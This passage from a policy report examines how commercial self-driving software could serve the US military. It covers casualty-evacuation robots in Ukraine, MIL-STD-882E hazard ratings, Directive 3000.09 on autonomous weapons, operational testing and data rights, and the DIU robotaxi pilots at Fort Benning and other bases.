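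Evacuation differs from resupply because the robot has to survive both legs of the trip, and it carries a person on the second. If it has an 85 percent chance of completing each leg, it delivers supplies on 85 percent of attempts but brings the casualty back on only 72 percent. On another 13 percent, it collects the casualty and then fails on the way back, which may leave the casualty lying in the open, far from the dugout and from anyone who can help. A second robot would then be sent to someone in a worse position than before the first attempt.

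The decision to load a casualty should therefore depend only on the return leg. If casualties have an 85 percent chance of surviving the ride, someone with a broken wrist who is 99 percent likely to survive another day in a dugout should wait, while someone with a 50 percent chance of surviving the day should go, assuming the hospital can save them. Conditions in Ukraine favour the ride in many cases. An interviewee told Small Wars Journal (2025) that evacuation by any armoured vehicle had become "practically impossible" and that the army had lost the "golden hour", the period in which treatment is most likely to save a badly injured person. A medical volunteer added that many soldiers lost limbs because tourniquets stayed on too long. Mukhina (2026), in *Robots won't replace armored vehicles, says Ukrainian company that builds both*, puts the shortage of armoured ambulances at 80 percent.

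Commercial driving software would therefore need a separate setting for carrying casualties. An empty robot that loses its link on the way out can reasonably stop and wait. If the link drops on the way back, stopping leaves a patient in view of enemy drones, so continuing slowly along a known track may be safer even if the robot's position is less certain.

### Who else bears the risk

The comparison between robot and soldier leaves out the risk to other people nearby. A robot that drives to the same dugout every night leaves tracks that lead Russian drones to the people inside. Soldiers still have to come out to unload it, and someone may go out to free it when it gets stuck. One news photograph from November 2026 shows members of a mobile fire group helping a robot that had driven onto sand beside the road between Kramatorsk and Druzhkivka.

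These risks reduce the benefit but usually do not cancel it. If walking a load forward causes a casualty on 5 percent of trips, and soldiers have to rescue the robot on one trip in ten at the same risk, using the robot lowers the casualty rate to 0.5 percent of trips. Total casualties would return to the original level if the unit made ten times as many trips. Commanders could check this by dividing the number of soldiers hurt while loading, unloading and recovering robots by the tons delivered.

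Unlike soldiers, civilians neither volunteered for the mission nor gain from the delivery. An operator steering through a village at night, with a narrow view and delayed video, may miss someone a driver in the cab would have seen or heard. If the robot injures a villager, the army has moved a risk from a soldier onto a person it was supposed to protect. Civilians can also benefit from the robots. Livingstone (2026), in *Ukraine ramps up ground robot production to spare soldiers, haul ammo*, reports that the robots that haul ammunition now also evacuate civilians from contested areas.

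Commercial self-driving software might help most with detecting civilians. Robotaxi companies have more evidence on detecting pedestrians than on almost anything else, and some of it should apply to people in ordinary clothes on a village street, if the robot's sensors are similar and mounted at a similar height. A teleoperated robot could use the pedestrian-detection software to brake for a person the operator has missed. Near the front, the operator would need a way to override the braking.

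### What the US Army can take from it

Small Wars Journal's *Army looks to small UGVs as Ukraine war reshapes battlefield robotics* (2026) describes the U.S. Army's growing interest in small ground robots. The Army has also tried robotic casualty evacuation in an exercise in Lithuania. Defence Blog's *U.S. Army tests robotic casualty evacuation in Lithuania exercise* reports that the manufacturer of one vehicle, the UNEX, says judges chose it in a competition partly because crews could operate it from a control station at long range.

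The Ukrainian argument is weaker for more expensive robots. Croxton (2026), in *Pentagon is beginning to follow Ukraine into wider use of ground robots*, observes that many American robots are more complicated than the expendable ones Kyiv buys. At the same rate as before, ten robots per casualty avoided, a vehicle at the Army's $650,000 limit costs $6.5 million for each casualty avoided, and one at the Robotic Combat Vehicle's price of almost $3 million costs nearly $30 million. A better vehicle may survive more trips and carry more, which would lower those figures. But an army that can afford only a few will hesitate to send them. Ukrainian soldiers already feel this hesitation about the Lancer, which The Next Web describes as too valuable to use as freely as a drone, even though it is built on a commercial vehicle to keep costs low.

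The front line in Ukraine also moves slowly, so a unit can scan a track, learn where the link fails, place relays and drive the route many times. An American brigade advancing 30 kilometres a day would cross new ground every night and could not use maps or experience from earlier routes. It would need software that drives well the first time it covers a route. DARPA's experiment in Texas tested this ability, but Ukraine's supply runs mostly do not test it.

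Much of the fighting takes place on open farmland, where a satellite terminal has a clear view of the sky and a relay drone has line of sight for kilometres. Forests, mountains and tall buildings would block both views. The soil, however, can make driving harder than it is elsewhere, because mud that traps a Lancer in November may have no equivalent on a desert range in California.

Tolerance for loss also differs, justifiably. Ukraine is short of soldiers, and if it doesn't use an unreliable robot, a soldier often has to walk under drone surveillance instead. On an American base in peacetime, a soldier could drive a truck in no particular danger, so c is close to zero and even a small risk to bystanders can outweigh the benefit of using the same robot.

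## The Pentagon's rules on safety, weapons and testing

If a soldier could drive a truck without particular danger, someone in the Army has to decide how much extra risk to accept by letting software drive it. The military follows different rules from robotaxi companies. Its main guide is MIL-STD-882E, a safety standard under which engineers rate each hazard and a named official accepts the remaining risk. Directive 3000.09 adds a review for certain weapons, and federal law requires independent testing of major programs in realistic conditions.

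### What each vehicle has to satisfy

A company that sells cars or trucks for American roads must certify that they meet the federal motor vehicle safety standards, which mostly concern equipment such as brakes, lights and seat belts. The standards do not apply to a vehicle that a manufacturer builds for the armed forces and sells directly to them under contractual specifications. The Army can therefore buy a robot with no seats or steering wheel without asking the civilian regulator for an exemption. A truck that a company owns and operates for the Army would not seem to qualify for this exclusion, since the company never sold it to the Army.

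The exemption matters little for driving software, because seat belt tests don't measure how well the software drives. The lack of outside pressure matters more. A robotaxi company needs permits in states such as California, has to report crashes to a federal regulator, and can expect lawsuits from people its cars injure. Soldiers generally cannot sue the government over service-related injuries. They can sue the supplier, but courts may protect a supplier that followed precise government specifications and warned the government of dangers it knew about. The warning requirement at least gives companies a reason to tell the Army about weaknesses they have already found.

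The Army has duties that a robotaxi company does not. Before a vehicle exposes anyone to a known risk, even in a demonstration, the Army must record who accepted that risk. It must also consider an enemy who wants the vehicle to fail. ISO 21448, the civilian standard for hazards that arise without a malfunction, does not cover that threat.

### Rating a hazard

The Department of Defense's system safety standard, *MIL-STD-882E*, dates from 2012. *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (Hales, 2023) describes the one formal change since then, issued in September 2023, which added the risk of harm to civilians. The working group had looked for a non-government standard to replace it, as federal policy encourages. Of 31 candidates, it fully evaluated only one, which it rejected partly because it gave too little guidance on analysing hardware, software and people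 together. By 2024 the group had listed 62 gaps in the military standard, according to a briefing published by NDIA, a defence industry association, and a new edition was to follow if the Pentagon approved. No new edition seems to have appeared, and a May 2026 safety supplement, *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (Department of the Air Force, 2026), still cites MIL-STD-882E.

Engineers using the standard start by rating how bad an accident could be. "Catastrophic" means a death, a permanent total disability, irreversible and significant environmental damage, or a loss of at least $10 million. "Critical" covers a permanent partial disability or the hospitalization of at least three people, "marginal" covers an injury that causes someone to miss at least a day of work, and "negligible" covers anything less. They then rate how likely the accident is, and a matrix combines the two ratings. The probabilities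 in this table are the standard's examples, which a program may replace.

| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (1 in 10 or more) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (1 in 100 to 1 in 10) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (1 in a million to 1 in 1,000) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
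| Improbable (below 1 in a million) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

The risk level determines who has to sign. Under the acquisition instruction that the standard cites, the service's top acquisition official accepts High risks, a program executive officer accepts Serious ones, and the program manager accepts the rest. Under reforms announced in November 2025, portfolio acquisition executives are taking over from program executive officers. For High and Serious risks, a representative of the soldiers who will use the vehicle must also agree, and must hold a rank equivalent to the signing official's.

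### A soldier in the grass

Suppose a self-driving supply truck is crossing a field and its software fails to detect a soldier lying in tall grass. The severity is catastrophic because the truck could kill the soldier.

The probability is harder to rate because the rating depends on the unit used. Suppose each truck lasts 50,000 miles and twice in that time drives straight at someone lying in its path. If the software fails to detect 5 percent of such people and every failure is fatal, the expected number of deaths is 0.1 per truck. That counts as frequent, so the risk is High. But the standard also lets a program measure probability per mile, and 0.1 deaths in 50,000 miles is two per million miles, which counts as remote and makes the risk only Serious.

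Adding a thermal camera that cuts the misses to 1 percent would still leave the risk at High when measured over a truck's life. But the probability per mile would fall below one in a million, making the risk Medium, so the program manager could accept it without going to anyone more senior. A fleet of 100 such trucks would still be expected to kill two soldiers. The standard partly guards against this by also describing each probability level in words. For a whole fleet, "improbable" means the accident is unlikely to happen at all. Reviewers should check the rating against those descriptions and ask how many deaths it implies.

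Before accepting the risk, the program has to try to reduce it. The possible measures, from most to least effective, are removing the hazard, changing the design, adding safety devices, adding warnings, and relying on procedures and training. A truck doing 25 mph on loose ground needs about 23 metres to stop, so if grass hides the soldier until the truck is 15 metres away, it can't stop in time even if its software detects the soldier immediately. Limiting the speed in tall grass to 19 mph would solve that part of the problem. A radio tag on every soldier could also make the truck stop, though an enemy might detect the tags. A horn would give a sleeping soldier a chance to move. An order not to lie down near supply routes is the cheapest measure, but the standard warns against relying on such orders alone when a hazard could kill.

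### How closely to examine the software

MIL-STD-882E treats software differently from mechanical parts such as brakes and axles. It requires engineers to judge software by how much damage it could do and how much control it has, because, it says, the failure probability of a single software function "cannot be based on historical data". Even millions of miles of commercial driving therefore cannot replace an examination of the software.

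The standard divides software into five control categories. For a function whose failure could kill, they lead to the following work.

| Control category | What the software does | Work the program must do |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Controls hardware, and nobody can reliably step in | Analyse requirements, architecture, design and code; test in depth |
| Semi-autonomous | Controls hardware, but an independent safeguard or an operator has time to act | The same |
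| Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that something else must complete, with several independent safeguards | The same, without the code |
| Influential | Gives information, but nobody needs to act on it to avoid an accident | Analyse requirements and architecture; test in depth |
| No safety impact | Nothing that affects safety | None |

If nobody is aboard, the truck's person detector belongs in the first category. Putting a safety driver in the cab might move it to the second, though the driver may also miss the soldier in the grass. Either way, the standard requires its most rigorous work. To avoid the code analysis, the Army would have to change how the truck operates. For example, the truck could stop at the edge of tall grass and continue only after a soldier confirmed that the way was clear, with independent safeguards in case the soldier was wrong. That would be safer, but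 it would give up much of the benefit of a self-driving truck.

Analysing the code makes sense for ordinary software, because an engineer can trace a rule such as "brake if the distance is below ten metres" to particular lines. A neural network has no line of code that recognises a soldier. Its code mostly multiplies and adds numbers, and the network can miss people even if the code has no errors. What the network has learned is in its weights, which are numbers adjusted during training. The standard's definition of software includes data, so the weights presumably need analysis too. But reading 50 million of them at one per second would take about 19 months, and the reader would learn almost nothing, because a weight has no meaning on its own.

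Requirements are also hard to verify. "Detect soldiers" is too vague to test, so an engineer might specify that the truck must detect a person lying in grass up to 60 centimetres high, at 25 metres, with fewer than one miss in 1,000 encounters. Showing that with 95 percent confidence takes about 3,000 independent encounters without a miss. Showing it separately for each combination of five kinds of grass and four kinds of light would take about 60,000, unless the engineers can argue that some conditions are easier than others.

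Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella (2023), in *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems*, sort the available checks into two groups. White-box methods need the source code or a model of the system, and usually suit single components. Black-box methods compare only inputs and outputs, and often suit the whole vehicle. The researchers, one of whom worked at the Army's research laboratory, warn of two problems that persist today. A network's score on a test set can inspire too much confidence, because relying on it means assuming that future data will resemble past data. Formal methods, which search exhaustively for dangerous states, are hard to apply to systems with so many possible states.

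Supplier secrecy makes white-box checks even harder. The standard doesn't exempt commercial software, but companies regard their code and weights as their most valuable property, and in the dispute over the Robotic Technology Kernel some refused to sell even single algorithms outright. The standard's optional guidance suggests testing a commercial product's inputs and outputs. Such testing is sensible, but it doesn't complete the code analysis required for a potentially fatal hazard.

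Civilian safety work can fill part of the gap. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) points out that the military standard defines few specific measures for each level of risk, and proposes using the car industry's standard, ISO 26262, to supply them. That should work for a crashed computer or a broken camera cable. It won't help much with the soldier in the grass, because ISO 26262 covers faults, and in that case every part is working as designed. JS-SSA's *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018), which the services wrote together, gives more detailed military guidance. The Department of Defense considers it "imperative" to develop its safety methods further for autonomous systems and AI.

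A program that skips the code analysis can still go ahead, but the program manager must record the software's contribution to the risk as High and either pay for the missing work or seek formal acceptance of a High risk. The standard therefore does more to make a senior official responsible for the risk than to stop the program. How well this protects soldiers depends on whether that official understands what the program left unchecked.

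The acceptance also applies only to one configuration of hardware and software. When engineers change the software overnight, as Kodiak's engineers did for the braking button, the safety staff have to be told and decide whether the old rating still holds. If the change creates a new hazard or worsens a known one, someone has to accept the risk again.

### When driving software becomes part of a weapon

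The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, took its current form in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has chosen. For both kinds, commanders and operators must be able to exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force.

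Some weapons also need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The Congressional Research Service (2026) lists the Pentagon's policy chief, its research chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff as the officials who give the first approval. For the second, the acquisition chief replaces the research chief. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need".

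DoD Directive 3000.09, which covers autonomous weapons, excludes unarmed platforms, so an unarmed supply truck can choose its own route, speed and destination without review under the directive. If the truck runs over a soldier in the grass, the accident is a safety problem under MIL-STD-882E rather than a case of an unauthorised weapon.

Adding a machine gun brings the vehicle under the directive, even if a soldier still selects every target through a remote screen. As long as the vehicle has no mode in which it selects targets itself, it would be at most a semi-autonomous weapon and would not normally need the senior review. A software update that added such a mode could make the review necessary, even though the vehicle would look the same.

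The difficult case is an armed robot that picks its own firing position. Suppose it is ordered to cover a road junction and its planner can choose between two hills. From one, the gun can reach only the road, and from the other it can also reach a farmyard. If a soldier approves each shot, the planner doesn't select the target, but it does decide which people the soldier sees on the screen. If the robot's weapon software also chooses targets, the position determines whom it can choose from. Reviewers would then need evidence about the planner as well as target recognition, and a record of safe driving would not show whether the planner picks suitable firing positions.

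Driving is even harder to separate from attacking when a robot is packed with explosives. If a vehicle like the old troop carrier that Ukrainian soldiers steered into Russian lines selected its own target and drove into it, the driving software would be the weapon's guidance system, and perception software that a company trained to avoid trucks would be used to select which truck to hit.

The directive may soon change. On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it and required annual reviews after that, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The deadline passed in early September, but no revised directive appears to have been made public by early December.

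Much of the argument is about definitions. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes that software which combines sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system. Under that definition, an unarmed truck might be at least partly covered by the rules if its perception software passed people's positions to a targeting network. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* argues for a more modest update. Congress may also intervene, since a Senate panel approved its own rules on AI and autonomous weapons in the summer, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

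### Testing against an opponent

Developmental testing checks whether a machine meets its specification, while operational testing checks whether ordinary soldiers can complete their mission with it against an opposing force. For a self-driving supply truck, a good operational test might have a support company make night deliveries for several weeks over ground that is new to the software. The opposing force would jam the radios, fly drones over the route and leave cardboard boxes on the track. The software developer's engineers would be present only if they would also be there in a war.

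The test should include crewed trucks on the same missions for comparison, and it needs enough runs to detect a difference between the two. If crewed trucks deliver 90 percent of their loads and driverless ones 75 percent, testers need about 100 runs with each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. A two-week demonstration with a handful of vehicles could easily miss it.

Congress created DOT&E, the Pentagon's test office, in 1983 so that someone outside a weapons program would judge its test results. The office approves test plans for the programs it oversees and reports to both the defense secretary and Congress. It gave the Infantry Squad Vehicle a poor combat rating even though the Army had good reason to want a better one.

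In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, about half its previous staff. Hegseth argued in a memo that the office did redundant and nonessential work, and officials expected the cuts to save more than $300 million a year. Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called the decision reckless.

DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), published in March, gives a first look at testing since then. At the end of September 2025, the reduced office was overseeing 173 systems, nearly four per staff member. It judged 16 of 26 tests adequate, about the same share as in earlier years. It found four of the 11 systems it could assess for effectiveness to be effective, or 36 percent, compared with 53 percent over the previous nine years. The drop may be due to chance, because with only 11 systems, a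 result at least that poor would occur about one time in five even if the underlying rate had not changed.

More worryingly, the office lacked the data for a full judgement in 10 of 28 evaluations because it had only early tests or early fielding to go on. Its reasons for inadequate testing include units receiving systems before any operational test, and tested versions differing from the fielded ones. Commercial driving software that changes every few weeks could easily have both problems.

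On autonomy, the report mostly lists what testers still lack. They need safe areas where several uncrewed systems can operate at once, with reserved radio frequencies and instruments to record what happens. They also need realistic simulators that can run a vehicle's actual hardware and software, more jammers of more types, and more staff who understand software and data analysis. The office plans to study how the recent staff cuts have affected expertise across the Pentagon's test workforce.

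Many ground robots may never reach this office. It chooses programs mainly by cost, by the interest of Congress or the Pentagon, and by whether they provide a critical combat capability. The Army's contracts for self-driving squad vehicles were far too small to qualify on cost. The report's Army section covers programs from medium trucks to missiles but has no chapter on an uncrewed ground vehicle. The Army will therefore probably judge most of these robots itself.

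### Faster purchasing and its critics

Officials have a strong case for buying faster. Major weapon programs now take more than 12 years on average to deliver a capability, according to GAO, the congressional auditor, and any driving software would be out of date by then. In April 2025 the president ordered the Pentagon to review its acquisition rules and remove unnecessary ones, and a strategy for faster purchasing followed that November. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reported in July 2026 that Hegseth had ordered a new portfolio manager for uncrewed systems. NSPM-11 is meant to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and to adapt commercial and open-source AI for military use, according to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego.

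DOT&E's acting head, Carroll Quade, also supports the change. The office wants to combine company, development and operational tests, which are now largely separate, and use data from each. That could be a real improvement for driving software. A company's logs might contain thousands of hours of useful driving that Army testers would otherwise ignore, and testers who start early can find faults while they are still cheap to fix.

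Critics worry that cutting delays will also remove safeguards. In a letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, asked how the Pentagon would protect soldiers, allies and civilians if a new directive shortened testing or weakened human judgement over the use of force. Gallego credits the existing rules with keeping weapons within set areas, allowing operators to stop them, and making them resistant to enemy manipulation. It is reasonable to want all three protections in a self-driving vehicle, but commercial fleets provide little evidence about resistance to enemy manipulation.

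GAO's findings suggest that testing is not the main cause of delay. Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of 40 programs entered the fast-track route with immature technology. GAO examined eight programs that are still on that route, and seven of them still have immature technology. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendation that programs should either start with mature technology or develop it separately. If immature technology is the bottleneck, cutting tests will mostly mean that units find the faults that would have been found on a test range. The case for speed is stronger when cheap robots carry water through an empty training area than when people may be sleeping in the grass, because in an empty area the Army can try a few robots and lose little if they fail.

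### What the contract has to demand

The Army needs the right to inspect company data if testers are to rely on it. MIL-STD-882E helps, but only when a contract calls for it. The government and supplier then share a hazard log, which lists each known hazard, its rating and the evidence that a fix worked. The government also receives "government purpose rights" to that material, which broadly means the government can use and share it for government work but not commercially. The Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.88* (2020) separately requires requests for proposals to include appropriate requests for data rights.

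Neither rule guarantees access to a driving stack. When the Pentagon buys commercial software, it normally gets the same licence as other customers, which rarely includes source code. The squad vehicle awards of August 2025 were "other transaction" agreements, a flexible type of contract that does not automatically include the usual clauses on data rights. The Army's rights therefore depend on what it negotiates, and its bargaining position is strongest before it chooses a supplier.

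To check the claims that companies make, a contract should provide for at least the following:

- Complete logs of every test drive, including sensor recordings, the software version, what the software detected and what it commanded, in a format that the Army can read without the company's tools.
- An agreed definition of an intervention, and a separate count of remote advice.
- A working copy of the software that Army engineers can run on their own recordings.
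- Notice of every update, with the results of the company's regression tests, and the right to keep one version fixed during a trial.
- Supervised access to the code, the weights and a description of the training data, for Army engineers or for an independent assessor whom both sides trust.

The working copy is particularly useful for testing whether the software detects the soldier in the grass. The Army could film thousands of people lying in different kinds of vegetation, keep the recordings secret and use them to test each new version of the software. If the company received the recordings instead, it could train on them, and a good score might show only that the network had learned those scenes. Recordings are a good way to measure detection, but they can't test everything, because a truck that braked earlier would have seen the next few seconds from a different place.

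Companies have fair reasons to resist some of these demands. Code can leak to a rival, and a small firm may have little else of value. The Army can reduce that risk by reading the code under supervision in a secure room, or by having an outside assessor review it and report only the findings. If the Army still has to give up one demand, it should probably be access to the source code. Reading the code can reveal a badly written emergency stop, but logs and a working copy of the software will show much more about whether the truck detects a soldier.

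## Driverless cars on Army bases

Among the military jobs proposed for commercial driving software, carrying soldiers around a base in the United States is the closest to what a robotaxi already does. The main roads are paved, there is no enemy fire, and a person in the car's path is more likely to be on a crosswalk than lying in tall grass. In May 2026 the Army and the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) launched a prize challenge, worth up to $30 million, to bring this kind of service onto bases. DIU (2026) says it wants "consumer-proven" technology for the Pentagon's more than 150,000 non-tactical vehicles, the ordinary cars, vans and pickups that move people and supplies around bases.

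Most of those vehicles stand idle for 22 or 23 hours a day, according to the solicitation, DIU's *Robotic Operation for Autonomous Delivery and Sustainment (ROADS)*. A shared car that worked six hours a day could in principle replace three to six of them. The real number would be lower, because many soldiers want rides at breakfast time and few do at 2 a.m. Some of the saving doesn't require self-driving, since soldiers could share ordinary cars through a booking app. Self-driving software would also save the time of the soldier who would have driven. Alex Miller, the Army's chief technology officer, wants soldiers to spend less time "driving water and MREs around post" (MREs are packaged rations).

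### Mapping, safety drivers, empty seats

Companies applied with a pitch of up to 15 slides. DIU could then pay as many as ten of them up to $500,000 each to demonstrate their vehicles, and send a smaller group to a base for a pilot of three to four months or more. Companies in the pilot are eligible for up to $10 million each. Five awards of that size would exceed the $30 million total, so some teams will get less.

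Nieberg lists the five teams that reached the pilot: Applied Intuition, Perrone Robotics, Bot Auto, Forterra with May Mobility, and Overland AI with Gatik. The trials are at Fort Benning, Georgia, and Fort Hood, Texas. The first vehicles arrived at Fort Benning on 4 November 2026. RBC-Ukraine's *Військові США пересідають на безпілотні автомобілі* (2026), which relays Army material, reports that the base will have four electric and two hybrid vehicles, from Applied Intuition, Perrone and the Forterra team. The other two teams are presumably going to Fort Hood, but very little is public about the trial there.

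At Fort Benning, human drivers first take the vehicles along approved routes to record mapping data. The Army expected this to take two or three weeks and to cover only paved roads. The software then drives with a safety driver aboard, and the cars would run with nobody at the wheel only after that stage. Officials expect the tests to continue through the end of 2026. But a three- to four-month pilot that began in November would last into February or March, so driverless operation may not start before 2027.

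Nobody seems to have published the criteria for moving from one phase to the next. DIU says the companies will expand what the software does "as the safety case matures" and asks them to minimise interventions per mile, but it gives no figure for either. Charles Auer, who heads the Fort Benning pilot, promises "rigorous testing with a safety driver on board". *Fort Benning Taxi Service*, Columbus State University's earlier proposal for self-driving taxis on the same base, did set out test scenarios and metrics. The Army may have agreed thresholds with the companies in private. If it hasn't, the decision to remove the safety driver could depend on the schedule rather than on evidence that the software is safe.

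The test miles alone can't justify removing the driver. If each company runs two cars at Fort Benning, and each car drives 60 miles a day for 25 working days after the mapping, each company will log 3,000 miles. By the rule used earlier for fatal crashes, 3,000 miles without a failure would show with 95 percent confidence only that the software fails less than once every 1,000 miles. That is enough testing to reveal frequent problems, such as a car halting at every speed bump, but serious crashes are much rarer. Each company therefore has to justify removing the driver mainly with evidence it gathered elsewhere, and use the base miles to check whether that evidence still applies.

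By early December 2026, neither the Army nor the companies appear to have published any results, intervention counts or incidents from the pilot.

### The hospital shuttle at Fort Bragg

Forterra says it has fielded robotaxis for soldiers at Womack Army Medical Center, at Fort Bragg in North Carolina. The service began in 2015, when the company was called Robotic Research. Two six-seat electric carts linked the hospital with a barracks for injured soldiers a third of a mile away. Government Technology's *Driverless Shuttles at Fort Bragg Boast Autonomous Future* says people drove the carts at first while a computer worked out what it would have done. Engineers compared the computer's choices with the drivers' and adjusted the software. This is a safe way to find bad decisions, but it can't show how other drivers would have reacted to the computer's choices.

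In 2017, Fort Bragg's leaders allowed the software to take over the driving with a safety driver aboard. *Army Shuttles Driving Themselves At Fort Bragg* (Price, 2017) describes a ride on which the cart met a car that had the right of way but didn't move. The cart stopped twice before the other driver went. Officials joked that the one thing the cart couldn't do was tell when somebody was waving it through.

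Testing up to that point had covered about 330 miles over close to 1,000 trips, and people had driven most of that distance. This is too little to show much about reliability. Officials expected to remove the safety driver within months, but it is unclear whether the carts ever ran without one. The Womack tests are much better evidence that soldiers wanted the service. One soldier who had lost a leg used it at least twice a week, and officials said it reduced missed medical appointments.

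Perrone Robotics, another of the current teams, equipped two shuttles for a yearlong pilot at Fort Carson, Colorado, that was due to start in September 2020. *Carson becomes a test bed for latest AV* (Prater, 2020) describes an evening loop between the barracks, the shops and a gym, with a top speed of 25 mph and a steward ready to take control. The Army article also states that the shuttles supported Level 5 automation, which means driving under any conditions, but a slow loop with a steward aboard could not have tested that claim.

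### Base and city compared

| Feature | City | Army base | Commercial evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | Paved, with marked lanes | Similar in the built-up area, gravel further out | Applies on paved roads |
| Maps | The company maps its service area | The company maps approved routes | The method applies, but each map needs checking |
| Speed | Often 50 km/h or more | Often lower | Applies, with extra margin |
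| Traffic law | State and local | Mostly the surrounding state's, plus the base's own rules | Mostly applies |
| People on foot | Individuals and crowds | Also troops marching in formation | Needs local tests |
| Large vehicles | Buses and trucks | Also tanks and troop carriers | Needs local tests |
| Entry | Open streets | Guards check identity at gates | Needs a new procedure |
| Closures | Roadworks and events | Also live firing near range roads | Needs live data from the base |
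| Restricted areas | Few | Airfields, ammunition points, tactical compounds | Needs local limits on the map |

At the lower speed of 25 mph, a car stops in about 15 metres instead of 21, assuming the same half-second delay and hard braking as in the earlier robotaxi example.

Marching formations are harder for the software to handle. At the Army's usual pace of 120 thirty-inch steps a minute, a column moves at about 1.5 metres per second. If two platoons leave a 10-metre gap between them, the gap takes more than six seconds to pass a given point. A five-metre car driving at 5 metres per second could cross an eight-metre road in less than three. A planner that treats the soldiers as ordinary pedestrians might correctly calculate that the car can get through without hitting anyone, but a driver who knows the base would wait for the whole column. Soldiers acting as road guards may also hold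 back traffic with hand signals, and the Womack carts failed in a similar situation. City police direct traffic by hand too, so companies should have some relevant data, but probably not on a trainee with a torch before dawn. Companies could test this cheaply on a training base.

Traffic on many bases also stops for a bugle call when soldiers raise or lower the flag, and some drivers get out and salute. A robotaxi that treated the stopped cars as a traffic jam and steered around them would drive past people standing in the road.

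A tank is about as wide as a highway lane, and its gun can stick out nearly two metres beyond the hull. Perception software trained on city traffic might track the hull but not the barrel. The crew has a poor view of the ground close to the tank, so a car that makes a safety stop in front of one may be out of the driver's sight. A company would need to mark places on the map, such as tank crossings, where the car must not make this stop.

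Human ride-share drivers must go through identity checks and vetting against FBI databases to pick up passengers at Fort Bragg, according to the U.S. Army's *Fort Bragg Welcomes Pilot Ride-Share Access Program*. A driverless car has no driver to vet, so the gate guard would have to check the passengers and establish that nobody had tampered with the car. Fort Benning avoids this for now by keeping the routes inside the base. Range roads can also close at short notice when a unit starts firing, and an existing map won't show the closure. The dispatch system would need to receive closures as they happen, and the car would have to refuse trips that use those roads.

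Much of the remaining evidence should apply directly, provided the car on the base has the same sensors and software as the one the company tested. This includes tests of the brakes, the backup computers, and how well the car detects other cars, cyclists and people in ordinary clothes. Monitoring in service should work too, since a peacetime base doesn't need radio silence. Each company still has to check the mobile signal along its routes, because DIU requires teleoperation as a fallback. Thousands of families using their phones on a graduation day at Fort Benning could overload the network, as a concert apparently did in San Francisco.

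Not every team has much of this evidence. DIU let companies apply with Level 2+ systems if they had a credible path to Level 4 within 12 to 24 months. At Level 2 a person must watch the road constantly, so a good record partly reflects that person's corrections and is weak evidence of how the car drives alone. Waymo, which has published the most extensive crash record of any robotaxi company, is not among the five teams, so its record can't serve as evidence for their systems.

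DIU also advertises that companies may be able to run vehicles without a driver on a base before regulators clear them to do so on public roads. This appeals to companies, and a base could be a sensible place to start, but the arrangement removes an outside check. The base commander, who has probably never read a safety case for a robotaxi, then has to do much of a regulator's job.

### What the cars record

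Nieberg reports that the routes at Fort Benning "explicitly exclude" sensitive places such as the airfield, ammunition supply points and tactical compounds. Safety alone would justify much of this exclusion. Drivers on an airfield need clearance from controllers and must give way to aircraft, which a robotaxi has not been trained to do. Radio transmissions can set off electrically fired explosives under some conditions, so armies restrict transmitters near ammunition, and a self-driving car transmits almost constantly. A car that got stuck at the gate of a tactical compound could also delay a unit leaving in an emergency.

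A self-driving car also surveys the base as it drives, because its cameras and lidar record buildings, fences, faces and number plates on every trip. One recording of a parking lot may be harmless, but three months of recordings could show when a unit's vehicles leave, how many come back and how often the guards change. Booking records add further detail. Forterra's system gives commanders a live map of every vehicle, which would also be useful to an intruder. In 2018 analysts noticed that a public map of exercise routes from the fitness app Strava showed the outlines of military bases, although no single jogger's route revealed much.

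A car that stays on approved streets may still record the inside of a compound, because lidar can reach well over 100 metres and cameras can reach further. The base could choose routes based on what is visible from them, or require the car's software to blank out certain directions in the recordings before saving them. Blanking out the live data as well would be dangerous, because the car could miss a pedestrian coming from that side.

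To address security, DIU screens participants before accepting them to the finals, asks each company how it protects mapping and sensing data, and requires compliance with Section 889, a law against buying telecommunications and video equipment from certain Chinese companies. But its public solicitation does not settle who owns the recordings, how long a company may keep them, or whether it may use them to train software for its other customers. Deleting the recordings later would not remove what the software had already learned from them. The Army should also find out who labels the images, since companies often send that work to contractors, and where the remote operators work, since they can watch live video shot inside the base.

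These limits reduce safety because developers lack footage of formations and tanks, and the limits make it harder to get. A reasonable arrangement would keep the full recordings on government computers, let vetted engineers work on them there, and release only the clips the base has reviewed.

### The same supplier on a different job

Forterra, Overland AI and Applied Intuition also work on the Army's tactical vehicles, so people will be tempted to treat a good result at Fort Benning as evidence for that work. People drew the same conclusion from the shuttle project at Womack. In a Fayetteville Observer article republished by Government Technology, Kristin Schaefer-Lay, an Army researcher on the project, said that "everything we're doing is transferable to other programs", and looked forward to autonomous vehicles in war zones as well as at home. The manager of the wider program told Business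 North Carolina that its lessons would "eventually benefit the warfighters on the battlefield".

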